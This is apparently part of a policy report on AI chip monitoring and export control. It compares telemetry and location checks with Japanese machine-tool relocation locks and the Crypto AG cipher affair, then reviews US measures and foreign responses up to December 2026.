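The last three could worry a European hospital or tax authority that uses an American cloud. Power readings contain no patient records, but a record of who rented which machines, and when, may include personal data and could be sensitive for a defence ministry. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. The allied government might then share some information with the United States, so the customer's protection would depend on the agreement between the two governments.

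### What customers already pay for privacy

Confidential computing gives some evidence of how much speed customers will give up for secrecy. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent when running language models in confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

An inference service that needs 1,000 GPUs would have to add 42 to 87 more to make up for a 4 to 8 percent loss. At $30,000 each, the extra GPUs would cost $1.3 million to $2.6 million. A company that paid this would presumably value the protection at least that highly. Leaving the mode off wouldn't show that a company values the protection less than that, since it might lack the expertise to use the mode or not know what its provider can see.

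The alternatives have much higher overhead. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to Chrapek and colleagues. Protected environments on ordinary processors are practical for some models. They reduced throughput by less than 10 percent when the model ran on one processor, but by 12 to 24 percent in some tests that split it between two.

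Major clouds offer confidential computing, which shows that a market for it exists, but not how many GPU customers turn it on. Chrapek and colleagues say that security requirements have slowed the adoption of language models in healthcare and finance, and that fears of data leaks led some companies to ban internal use of the models.

However, these customers mostly want to protect prompts, records and model weights. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, note that GPUs expose performance counters more openly than ordinary processors do. NVIDIA's confidential mode switches those counters off, so a hospital that uses it to protect patient records also hides its kernels from anyone reading the counters. That doesn't show the hospital would pay to hide the kernels alone. The provider can still measure network traffic in this mode, so a customer that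 mainly wants to hide its parallelism layout would benefit little from buying it.

Neither the trade groups' comments nor Heim and colleagues' interviews with providers are a survey of customers. A cloud company could get better evidence by offering the same GPUs under two contracts, with a discount for customers who let a regulator receive their readings. The discount needed to persuade each type of customer would show how much they value privacy. But the contract would have to explain what a recipient could infer from the readings. A customer who saw only a list of fields, such as "NVLink bytes" and "tensor activity", might accept the discount without realizing that those two readings could reveal the width of its model.

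## Machine tools that detect their own relocation

Since at least 2007, Japanese companies have sold machine tools that stop working when someone moves them. Machine tools cut or grind metal and other hard materials into parts, and the most precise ones can make parts for weapons. The relocation lock is a useful precedent for monitored AI chips because the maker also builds it into expensive equipment and keeps some control over it after the sale. The lock senses only movement, so the maker learns where a machine is but nothing about the parts the customer makes.

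### Why governments control machine tools

Machine tools that cut car parts can also make centrifuges for enriching uranium, an example given in *安全保障貿易管理の最近の動向* (2025) from Japan's trade ministry, METI. Japan's export control rules, in the English version from Japanese Law Translation, list certain machine tools alongside plutonium compounds and other nuclear items. The listed machines can work metals, ceramics or composites, and can be fitted with an electronic controller that guides them along at least two axes at once, which lets them cut curves. A five-axis machine can typically move along three axes and rotate about two, so it can make very complicated shapes.

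An export licence covers a particular buyer and use, but a machine tool can outlast the company that bought it. Japan therefore asks buyers for written assurances. In the sample letter in the Japanese machine-tool association's guide, *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (JMTBA, 2024), the buyer promises not to make weapons of mass destruction and not to resell or move the machine without the exporter's consent. The relocation lock is meant to help when a buyer breaks that promise.

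### How the lock works

A Taiwanese specification, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), describes a version with a motion sensor:

1. The sensor has its own backup power, so it records movement even when the machine is switched off.
2. If the machine moves further than a set distance, the sensor signals the controller, which locks the machine.
3. A service engineer visits with a laptop, and the maker's staff connect to it remotely to check the new location.
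4. If they approve the move, they unlock the machine and record its new position.

Another design, described in a patent application published by the European Patent Office, uses a rotation sensor, since a machine tends to turn as people move it. The Taiwanese specification also describes a software version with no motion sensor. Three to six months after delivery, the controller displays a QR code, which the customer scans with a phone. The maker's website checks the phone's location and issues a code, which service staff enter at the machine. If nobody enters it within seven days, the machine locks.

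### Who introduced it, and what regulators did

Mazak, a large Japanese manufacturer, announced in December 2007 that it was fitting relocation detectors to every new machine. Each move would require a new passcode from the company. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), Mazak claimed this was the first such system designed to prevent export violations.

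Citizen, another Japanese manufacturer, may have installed detectors earlier. *Miyano Jnc60 Repair Manual*, an anonymous copy of a text that appears to come from Citizen's US distributor, dates the first detectors on Citizen's Cincom machines in Asia to 2001. According to the same text, they became standard on all new Citizen machines in April 2007. The copy is a poor source, so the 2001 date is uncertain.

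METI first praised the detectors, then rewarded their use, and later required them for some sales. The praise came in *厳正な輸出管理の実施について*, a notice METI issued in March 2007 in response to a series of suspected export violations.

Buyers normally needed the exporter's consent before moving a controlled machine. In November 2009, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2009) dropped that condition for machines with a detector, as long as the machine stayed in the same country and its owner and user didn't change. The maker had to guarantee that the machine would stop working after a move to another factory, another building on the same site or even another floor. It also had to keep the password secret and get the exporter's consent before releasing it, so restarting the machine after a move still required a check. In October 2010, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について*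 (2010) extended the exemption from one entry on the control list to the whole category.

In March 2014, METI made detectors a condition of stock sales to certain destinations. In a stock sale, a local dealer buys machines before finding customers for them. The change allowed stock sales to China and India, but it also applied to seven destinations, including Taiwan, Thailand and Singapore, where dealers could previously stock machines without detectors. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from a Japanese trade-control organization, asked METI to exempt those seven. According to the letter, METI introduced the rule because buyers' assurances had been repeatedly breached.

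### What leaves the factory

The amount of information the maker receives varies, but in every system it concerns the machine's location and not its work.

| System | What the maker receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mazak | A request for a new passcode | At installation and after each move |
| DMG MORI | The site's registered coordinates and a second GPS reading taken there | When an employee unlocks the machine |
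| Taiwanese software version | The phone's location and details the customer enters on a website | Three to six months after delivery |
| Taiwanese version with a motion sensor | The laptop's location, the machine's position and the distance it moved | After the machine locks |

*Export Control*, by the German-Japanese manufacturer DMG MORI, describes how the company unlocks a machine. Staff register the planned location and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading on site, and the machine stays locked unless the reading matches the planned location.

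Someone who obtained these records could learn when a customer opened a factory or moved production, but not how many hours the machine ran or what it made. A machine that moves twice in ten years might produce three location checks, counting the one at installation. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, takes readings once a minute by default.

Some designs come closer to telemetry than the table suggests. The Taiwanese sensor keeps 30 days of acceleration, tilt and altitude readings. Cutting makes a machine vibrate, so if the sensor took readings fast enough, its log might show when the machine was running, and perhaps something about the kind of cutting. The specification gives no sampling rate and doesn't describe sending the log to the maker. The unlocking procedure also connects the machine's controller to a laptop that the maker's staff can operate remotely. Controllers usually store the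 programs for making parts, so the customer has to trust the staff to look only at what they need.

### What buyers and makers had to put up with

Mazak's US president expected some customers to be reluctant to buy machines with detectors, but there is little direct evidence of how many were. DMG MORI says it fits detectors to all its machines, so the detectors evidently haven't made them unsellable. But customers who wanted a new Mazak couldn't buy one without a lock, so sales are a weak measure of how buyers felt.

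The lock complicates a merger, a bankruptcy, scrapping a machine or evacuating it from a disaster, because owners should consult the supplier first, according to JMTBA's guide. According to a warning plaque reproduced in the guide, strong vibration, as well as a move, can stop the machine. Owners who break their assurances may lose service even for machines that comply, under separate guidance from JMTBA (2024).

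Makers complained more openly in a survey that CISTEC quotes in its letter. Members reported that adding a detector to a small lathe would make its price completely uncompetitive. Because only certain people could enter the password, companies without a local service network had to send staff from Japan. CISTEC added that Japanese makers already had to do more than their American and European competitors to track exported machines. It was lobbying for a lighter rule, so these may be the worst cases, but they show why a maker might hesitate to fit locks if its competitors didn't.

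### How well it has worked

The lock is meant to make the machine useless after a move, but it doesn't prevent the move. As of 2021, machine tools still accounted for almost all breaches of Japanese export assurances, according to JMTBA and CISTEC's *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021). The two organizations asked METI not to count a case as a breach if the detector had locked the machine. As proof, the exporter would send photographs of the whole machine, the lock display and the serial number.

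They probably wouldn't have made this request unless locks had stopped some machines after unauthorized moves, but they gave no figures. They also asked for concrete incentives 14 years after METI's first praise, so the 2009 benefit evidently hadn't satisfied them.

Machine tools from countries that restrict exports to Russia have continued to turn up in its arms industry. In April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of 66 pieces of foreign equipment in Russian arms plants, including German, Japanese and Taiwanese products, as reported in LB.ua's *ГУР публікує перелік іноземного обладнання що працює на російський ВПК* (2026). Some of the plants make parts for cruise missiles. The agency represents one side in the war, but others have also documented the trade:

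- A Moscow company imported more than $20 million of computer-controlled machine tools from January 2023, including Taiwanese machines that came through third countries. The Washington Post's finding appears in a report by 劉 (2024), in *台灣工具機轉運俄國造武器*.
- More than $3.7 million of South Korean manufacturing equipment reached Russia in 2024 and 2025, partly through China, Turkey and India, according to *Високоточне обладнання з Південної Кореї продовжує потрапляти до Росії попри санкції*. Lathes made up only $211,000 of this, and most of the rest was cutting tools and components.

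These cases don't show how often relocation locks fail. Calculating that would require knowing which machines had locks and whether those locks worked. The Ukrainian agency wants manufacturers to fit their equipment with GPS trackers that it can't run without, which suggests that at least some of the machines had no such device.

The cases show several gaps in a lock on new machines. Machines built before locks became standard can stay in use for decades and change hands several times. Taiwan's economy minister said it was still unclear whether some machines reported in Russia had left before the export ban or come through third countries, according to 聯合新聞網's *台灣工具機遭指流向俄軍用*. Leasing can also hide the real user, a problem the Ukrainian agency raises in UNN's *GUR identified 50 foreign machine tools operating for the Russian military-industrial complex*. A lock on complete machines also doesn't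 cover cutting tools or components that a customer buys separately.

Components matter more as Russia turns to other suppliers. Chinese machines make up a growing share of the agency's later list, in LB.ua's *ГУР оприлюднило дані про іноземне обладнання яке використовують російські виробники балістики* (2026), and many of them use European, Japanese or Taiwanese controllers, motors and bearings. One Chinese five-axis machine was at the plant that makes Iskander-M ballistic missiles, and the Japanese relocation locks could not have stopped it from running.

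The lock also depends on the maker's honesty, because the maker controls the code and can unlock the machine if it is willing to break the rules. In 2009, Japanese police arrested one former and three current employees of the machinery maker Horkos on suspicion of illegally exporting machine tools to China and South Korea (AFP, *Japan firm suspected of illicit China exports*, 2009). More recently, German investigators accused the manufacturer Spinner of supplying Russia with over 20 machines worth about €5.5 million.

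### What carries over to AI chips

The most useful part of the precedent is its narrow purpose. The Japanese system worked with very little information because it checked one fact, and only when something had changed. Similarly, a regulator that wants to prevent smuggling can ask for a chip's identity and location, but not its tensor activity or memory in use.

AI chip makers could also control unlocking, as machine tool makers do, since NVIDIA already issues the software its chips need. But this would give the maker considerable power over its customers. If one machine tool is locked, a factory may be able to keep working on the others, whereas wrongly locking 1,024 GPUs would stop a whole training run. Foreign buyers would also have to consider whether a government could order the maker to withhold the unlock code.

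A government could make a lock more attractive by offering a benefit, as METI did in 2009. It could require less paperwork for chips that prove their location, or let a customer move them between its own data centres without asking first. Buyers might reasonably worry that the lock would later become mandatory, since METI took only seven years to go from praising detectors to requiring them for some sales.

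The biggest difference between GPUs and machine tools is that GPUs can be rented and used remotely. A customer in a restricted country can rent a GPU abroad and use it over the internet, which would never trigger a relocation lock. A company can also order parts from a foreign factory, but it then has to get them across a border, where customs officers can inspect them.

Unlocking servers in person would also be slow at scale. If an engineer needed half an hour to check and unlock each eight-GPU server, the 128 servers in the 70-billion-parameter run would take 64 hours. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. Data-centre staff also move servers for repairs, and under METI's standard, moving a server to another floor would lock it. Checking the chips online would be much cheaper, but the maker would lose the independent evidence that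 a visit provides.

Software updates make it harder to limit a GPU to reporting its location. A GPU's owner relies on regular updates from its maker, and the maker could use them to fix a faulty lock or to collect more data. An update can't make a machine tool's motion sensor report the shape of a part, because the sensor doesn't measure shape. But a GPU already has the counters that reveal a model's width, and an update could add their readings to its location reports. A chip maker could get closer to the machine tool's design by putting the location check in a separate component with no connection to those counters.

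## The Crypto AG affair

Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, didn't know that the CIA and West German intelligence owned it, whereas buyers of Japanese machine tools knew about the relocation lock. The agencies had weakened some of the cipher machines so that they could read the customers' messages. More than 120 governments bought from the company over the years, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to IAPP's *Intelligence coup of the century*, a summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

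The Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story in February 2020. They had a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Some readers doubted the leak at first, and Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) asked whether it was disinformation.

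The most reliable public account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee interviewed 32 current and former officials and obtained its own copy of the CIA history. It had no doubt that the history was genuine, though it found some details about Switzerland were wrong. The journalists had not published the full text by then, so outsiders could not check most of it.

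### From the purchase to the break-up

Crypto AG's founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, helped American codebreakers long before he sold the company. He had a "gentlemen's understanding" with William Friedman, a cryptographer at the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Security Archive's *Judge Calls on Congress to Fix PRA Loopholes* (2020). In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich to run the company together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

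The Post reported that, at the operation's peak, Crypto AG's products accounted for at least 40 percent of the machine-encrypted messages the NSA decoded and about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reports. The South American dictatorships that cooperated in Operation Condor, a campaign against their opponents, also used the machines. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) raises the question of what American officials therefore knew about the atrocities.

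In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG sales engineer, and accused him of spying. He came home in January 1993 after nine months in prison. The company dismissed him that spring, and Swiss journalists took up his case. The BND left the partnership at the end of 1993, but the CIA kept the company until about 2018. It was then broken up, and successor firms took over its business.

According to the GPDel, Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with Crypto AG in 1994. Only two could report any alleged tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German capital. They closed the inquiry in 1995 without finding out who owned the company. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they sent it a letter summarizing their inconclusive results.

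Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. It was collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could read other countries' messages too, and it later did this with American consent.

### A machine that worked for its users

A cipher machine scrambles a message using a secret key, and a recipient with the same key can unscramble it. If the design is good, an eavesdropper can do little better than try every possible key. Crypto AG's weak machines scrambled and unscrambled messages correctly, so customers saw no malfunction. But American intelligence had designed the encryption with a weakness that let its codebreakers read messages with far less work than trying every key would take.

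They still had to intercept each message and do some computing. In a passage that the GPDel quotes, the Post explained that the NSA hadn't installed simple back doors or programmed the machines to give away their keys. The altered encryption cut some tasks from months to seconds. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, and each bit removed from a key halves the number of possibilities. Cutting a three-month search to one second is therefore like shortening the key by

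log₂(7,800,000) ≈ 23 bits.

A customer who thought a machine had a 56-bit key would have had only 33 bits of protection against the NSA. An attacker who didn't know about the weakness might still have faced the full 56 bits.

The machine didn't need to send any extra data, because the customer was already transmitting the messages by radio or cable. A customer who monitored the line for suspicious traffic would have seen only their own encrypted messages.

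A weakness designed for one reader can also benefit others. The Swiss learned to exploit the one in Crypto AG's machines. According to a passage from the CIA history quoted by Intel Today, at least two countries, and possibly as many as six, were reading the messages.

### Why inspection mostly failed

As early as 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development told Swiss police that American and German intelligence owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines meant for export. Army signals experts advised the police to test a suspect machine from abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country.

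A year later, the experts concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out the claim. They had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its user manual, which could have been a sign of tampering or just a mistake in the manual.

The test was difficult partly because the machines contained no suspicious component. An inspector had to find a flaw in the mathematics, which takes much the same skill as breaking the code. The GPDel considers the two abilities inseparable. Many customers presumably bought their machines because they lacked that expertise. Crypto AG also made "strong" machines, so a clean result for one customer's machine was little evidence that another's was secure.

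Devices were still hard to check in 2020. When Swiss trade officials asked how to test those awaiting export, the government's cybersecurity delegate advised that testing would take a lot of time and was unlikely to produce reliable answers. He thought it unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry declined to lend.

Swiss authorities had more success with their own equipment. According to the GPDel, every check indicated that Crypto AG had never sold them a weak machine. The authorities also found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device. However, they had their own codebreakers, influence over domestic suppliers and inside information about the weak designs, which most customers lacked. Even so, another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services.

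Public warnings didn't end Crypto AG's business. A 1998 article in Covert Action Quarterly, quoted by Intel Today, alleged that the United States was reading the messages of 120 countries that had bought from the company. When the full story leaked 22 years later, Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) remarked that it wasn't new. The leak mainly added documents proving who owned the company.

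### How Switzerland responded

In December 2019, before the story was published, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies, apparently to avoid bad publicity. The GPDel found that the ministry had no legal basis for the suspension.

In February 2020, the trade office filed a criminal complaint over possible violations of export law, and police seized almost 400 devices the following month. In June, the government postponed its decision on 15 export applications until the criminal investigation ended, although its export-control group had found no legal reason to refuse them. The committee thought export law was the wrong tool, since it requires a licence only for strong encryption.

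The delay hurt others besides the successor companies. Friendly countries were waiting for deliveries, and the Swiss army depended on some of the same suppliers. The defence ministry couldn't say how a bankruptcy would affect the army.

The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities, because its intelligence service had cooperated with the Americans. No defence minister had known of this before 2019. In a Swissinfo article, the lawyer Oliver Diggelmann called the affair a clear violation of Swiss neutrality, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question of a violation mattered only if the authorities had known.

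The GPDel found that Swiss law still lets the country's intelligence service and a foreign agency jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other states. It didn't call for a ban on such operations, but it wanted the government to decide when ministers must approve one.

### What a buyer can infer

A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to who controls it. Within days of the story breaking, Huitema (2020) noted in *The intelligence coup of the century* that buying from a neutral country doesn't guarantee freedom from CIA interference. Swiss police couldn't trace Crypto AG's owners even with the power to question its directors, and a foreign customer would have had much less chance. Buyers of NVIDIA's chips already know that the company is American, so for AI chips the affair is mainly a warning against assuming that a manufacturer in a neutral country would solve the problem.

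A vendor's denial is also weak evidence, since an honest vendor and a dishonest one would both issue it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip has a hidden function. An honest vendor would always deny it, and a dishonest one would deny it 99 times in 100. After a denial, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 9.9 percent.

The value of a clean inspection depends on how likely the inspection was to find the function. If the buyer's engineers would detect it 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the function is present from 10 percent to about 8 percent, and if they would detect it 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. The Swiss test of 1982–83 was probably closer to the 20 percent case.

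The same arithmetic means that a denial is no sign of guilt. Employees may also sincerely deny a hidden function because they don't know about it. At Crypto AG, most of the people the police questioned knew nothing definite. A buyer also can't rely on the vendor's home government to clear the vendor, since the Swiss intelligence service misled the Swiss police.

Buyers should test the chips they receive rather than a sample the vendor chooses, because Crypto AG sold different versions to different customers. Comparing their firmware with that of chips sold in the vendor's home market could reveal a special export version. A pass from NVIDIA's attestation service wouldn't rule out a harmful version, because it shows only that the firmware came from NVIDIA.

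A buyer can't estimate from the Crypto AG case alone how likely an AI chip is to contain a hidden function. The GPDel cites a 2007 Swiss fact sheet, which claimed that many makers of encryption devices built weaknesses into devices for certain customers, and that American intelligence and some of its allies were behind the practice. If that was right, Crypto AG wasn't an isolated case. But intelligence agencies had an unusually strong reason to target cipher makers, because their customers used the machines for the messages the agencies wanted to read.

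### Declared monitoring and hidden weaknesses

Crypto AG's owners depended on secrecy, whereas most proposals for AI chips would tell buyers about the monitoring.

| | Weak Crypto AG machines | Declared telemetry from AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer knows | Nothing about the hidden readers | Which readings leave the chip and who gets them |
| How information leaves | In messages the customer sends anyway | In separate reports the customer may be able to inspect or block |
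| What the recipient learns | The text of secret messages | Power, activity, memory and traffic readings |
| What an inspector looks for | A flaw in the mathematics | Data that isn't on the declared list |

A buyer who knows about the monitoring can negotiate over it, demand a discount or refuse the chip, so a government that wants access may be tempted to hide the monitoring. The US government announced the Clipper chip's back door, and the chip attracted few users. Crypto AG sold its secretly weakened machines for decades.

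Customers can also keep an AI cluster off outside networks and carry any reports out by hand, whereas a cipher machine was useful only if its messages left the building.

Even if the list of readings is accurate, the chip could have other functions that aren't disclosed. An AI chip normally works on unencrypted prompts and weights, so a hidden function could steal much more than the declared telemetry would reveal. Regular reports could also make the theft harder to notice, because a customer would probably investigate a chip that unexpectedly contacted an outside server, but not one that was supposed to do so every minute. The stolen data could be hidden in the random part of a valid signature, as with the verdicts described earlier.

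The closest equivalent to a weak Crypto AG machine would be a chip that generates predictable encryption keys. Suppose it is meant to choose among 2¹²⁸ keys but chooses among only 2⁴⁰. The encrypted data would look normal and decrypt correctly. But someone who knew the flaw and could test a billion keys a second would need at most about 18 minutes to find the right one.

This attack doesn't require telemetry, so a customer who refused a monitored chip could still be vulnerable to it. The Crypto AG affair is therefore a better argument against closed hardware in general than against declared monitoring. Some proposals for on-chip checks would publish the design, which addresses the concern more directly than removing the telemetry would.

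The GPDel proposed that Switzerland buy encryption technology only from companies that develop and make it in the country, preferably under proven Swiss ownership. Few governments could do the same for AI chips, because only a handful of companies make them. China, whose officials have questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors, has its own chip makers, but most other buyers would have to choose which foreign supplier to trust.

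## How foreign buyers have responded to monitoring in AI chips

China's government has publicly challenged NVIDIA over monitoring in its chips, while Malaysia's has promised to follow whatever rules Washington sets. Neither response is a good measure of whether buyers trust the monitoring, because China is trying to replace American chips anyway and Malaysia's data centres would find it hard to do without them.

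### The back-door dispute in China

In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips end up. The White House backed location checks that July. The same year, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether such features could act as back doors into secure systems. Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the bill appears to have fuelled the regulator's concerns.

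NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors, and argued that building either into a GPU would be a bad idea. As with Crypto AG, the denial alone is weak evidence. Transformer correctly points out that a location check needs neither feature, but the regulator could reasonably worry about what a later software update might add to the check.

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. TRT World reported that analysts doubted the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since said it halted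 H200 shipments to China. Chinese objections to monitoring could explain the lack of deliveries, but so could American licence conditions or disagreements over price.

Other buyers in China want the chips enough to smuggle them. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). These buyers evidently don't worry much about hidden functions. Their purchases don't show whether they would accept open monitoring, because they can run smuggled chips without reporting to anyone.

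Distrust of monitoring and support for Chinese chip makers would lead to somewhat different policies:

| | If distrust is the main motive | If industrial policy is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that China restricts | Any foreign chip that can report to its maker | Chips that Chinese companies can replace |
| Users it restricts | Mainly government and critical infrastructure | Ordinary companies too |
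| What would change its mind | Independent tests or a new design | A shortage of Chinese chips |

The evidence so far fits both distrust of American chips and a commercial motive. The Chinese regulator's questions followed an American proposal to track chips, which suggests distrust. But China was also reportedly trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026, so it had a commercial reason to discourage imports. The motives overlap, since a country that fears foreign control of its chips has a security reason to make its own.

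Chinese companies may be less worried about monitoring than their government is. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman opens by citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A developer that rents GPUs there lets a foreign operator measure its power use and network traffic. If the operator has enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA may get readings too.

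### What a location check has to disclose

A delay-based location check times a chip's signed reply to work out how far away the chip could be. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take 26 milliseconds to make the round trip even over a perfect cable. Any faster reply rules out Shenzhen, provided nobody has extracted the chip's signing key.

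A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, because congestion or an indirect route could also delay it. The server can repeat the check and keep the fastest time. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the cost of the chips.

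A daily location check, like daily attestation, produces far less data than usage readings taken every minute. More importantly, the replies can't be used to calculate a model's width, numeric precision or batch size. The recipient would learn how many chips an operator had and roughly where they were. A busy GPU might answer more slowly, so checks every few seconds could reveal when it was working, but daily checks would reveal almost nothing about that.

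Like a relocation lock, a location check can't detect remote use, so the US government has begun to ask about customers as well.

### American measures as of December 2026

Foreign buyers face a mixture of proposed law, regulation in force and conditions set by NVIDIA.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the buyer may have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law | The chips' location, or the chips themselves to inspectors |
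| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Who its customers are and who owns them |
| NVIDIA's condition for Southeast Asian cloud partners | Reported earlier in 2026 | Whatever NVIDIA requires through Fleet Intelligence |
| NVIDIA's condition for neoclouds outside the US | Announced on 30 November, without a start date | Identity and location, and possibly workload readings |

The Chip Security Act would leave the choice of security mechanism largely to the Commerce Department. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, so the bill wouldn't necessarily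 make chips report anything. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming could move incriminating equipment first.

The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable. In early December, lawmakers were considering including parts of it in the annual defence act, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

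The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation. If Foster is right, the main obstacle may be commercial. In Transformer's view, NVIDIA's underlying worry is that overseas customers would trust it less if its chips were tracked.

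The remote-access rule is already in force. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes subsidiaries of such companies.
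- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.
- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 therefore counts for about 16,000 units, and 1,024 of them for 16.4 million. A Chinese company that rented H100s for the 70-billion-parameter run would exceed the threshold. Working this out requires no readings from the chips, because the threshold depends on their computing capacity rather than their use.

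The rule instead requires suppliers to ask a data centre whether any of its customers fall under the restrictions, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. Chips already installed can also come under the rule if the data centre's customers change.

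An operator that claimed an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, might have to show what a customer was running. Workload readings, such as measurements of traffic between the GPUs, could be part of the evidence, but a contract or a written statement from the customer might be enough.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill to change this. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to authorize the rule explicitly.

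### NVIDIA's own conditions

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to be official NVIDIA partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. NVIDIA has also reportedly told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their computing services to customers outside China.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. The stated purpose requires only identity and location, but by default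 the software also sends readings that a recipient could use to estimate a model's width.

At the Senate hearing three days later, Huang blamed smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track. He said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that his prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion.

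NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that NVIDIA was committed to sharing information with the US government, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He was speaking about smuggling in general and did not promise to hand over telemetry, but a foreign customer would have trouble ruling out that NVIDIA would do so.

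### Responses in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe

Malaysian ministers have treated the American rules as a condition of doing business. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia has also promised to tell data-centre operators not to serve companies on a US blacklist.

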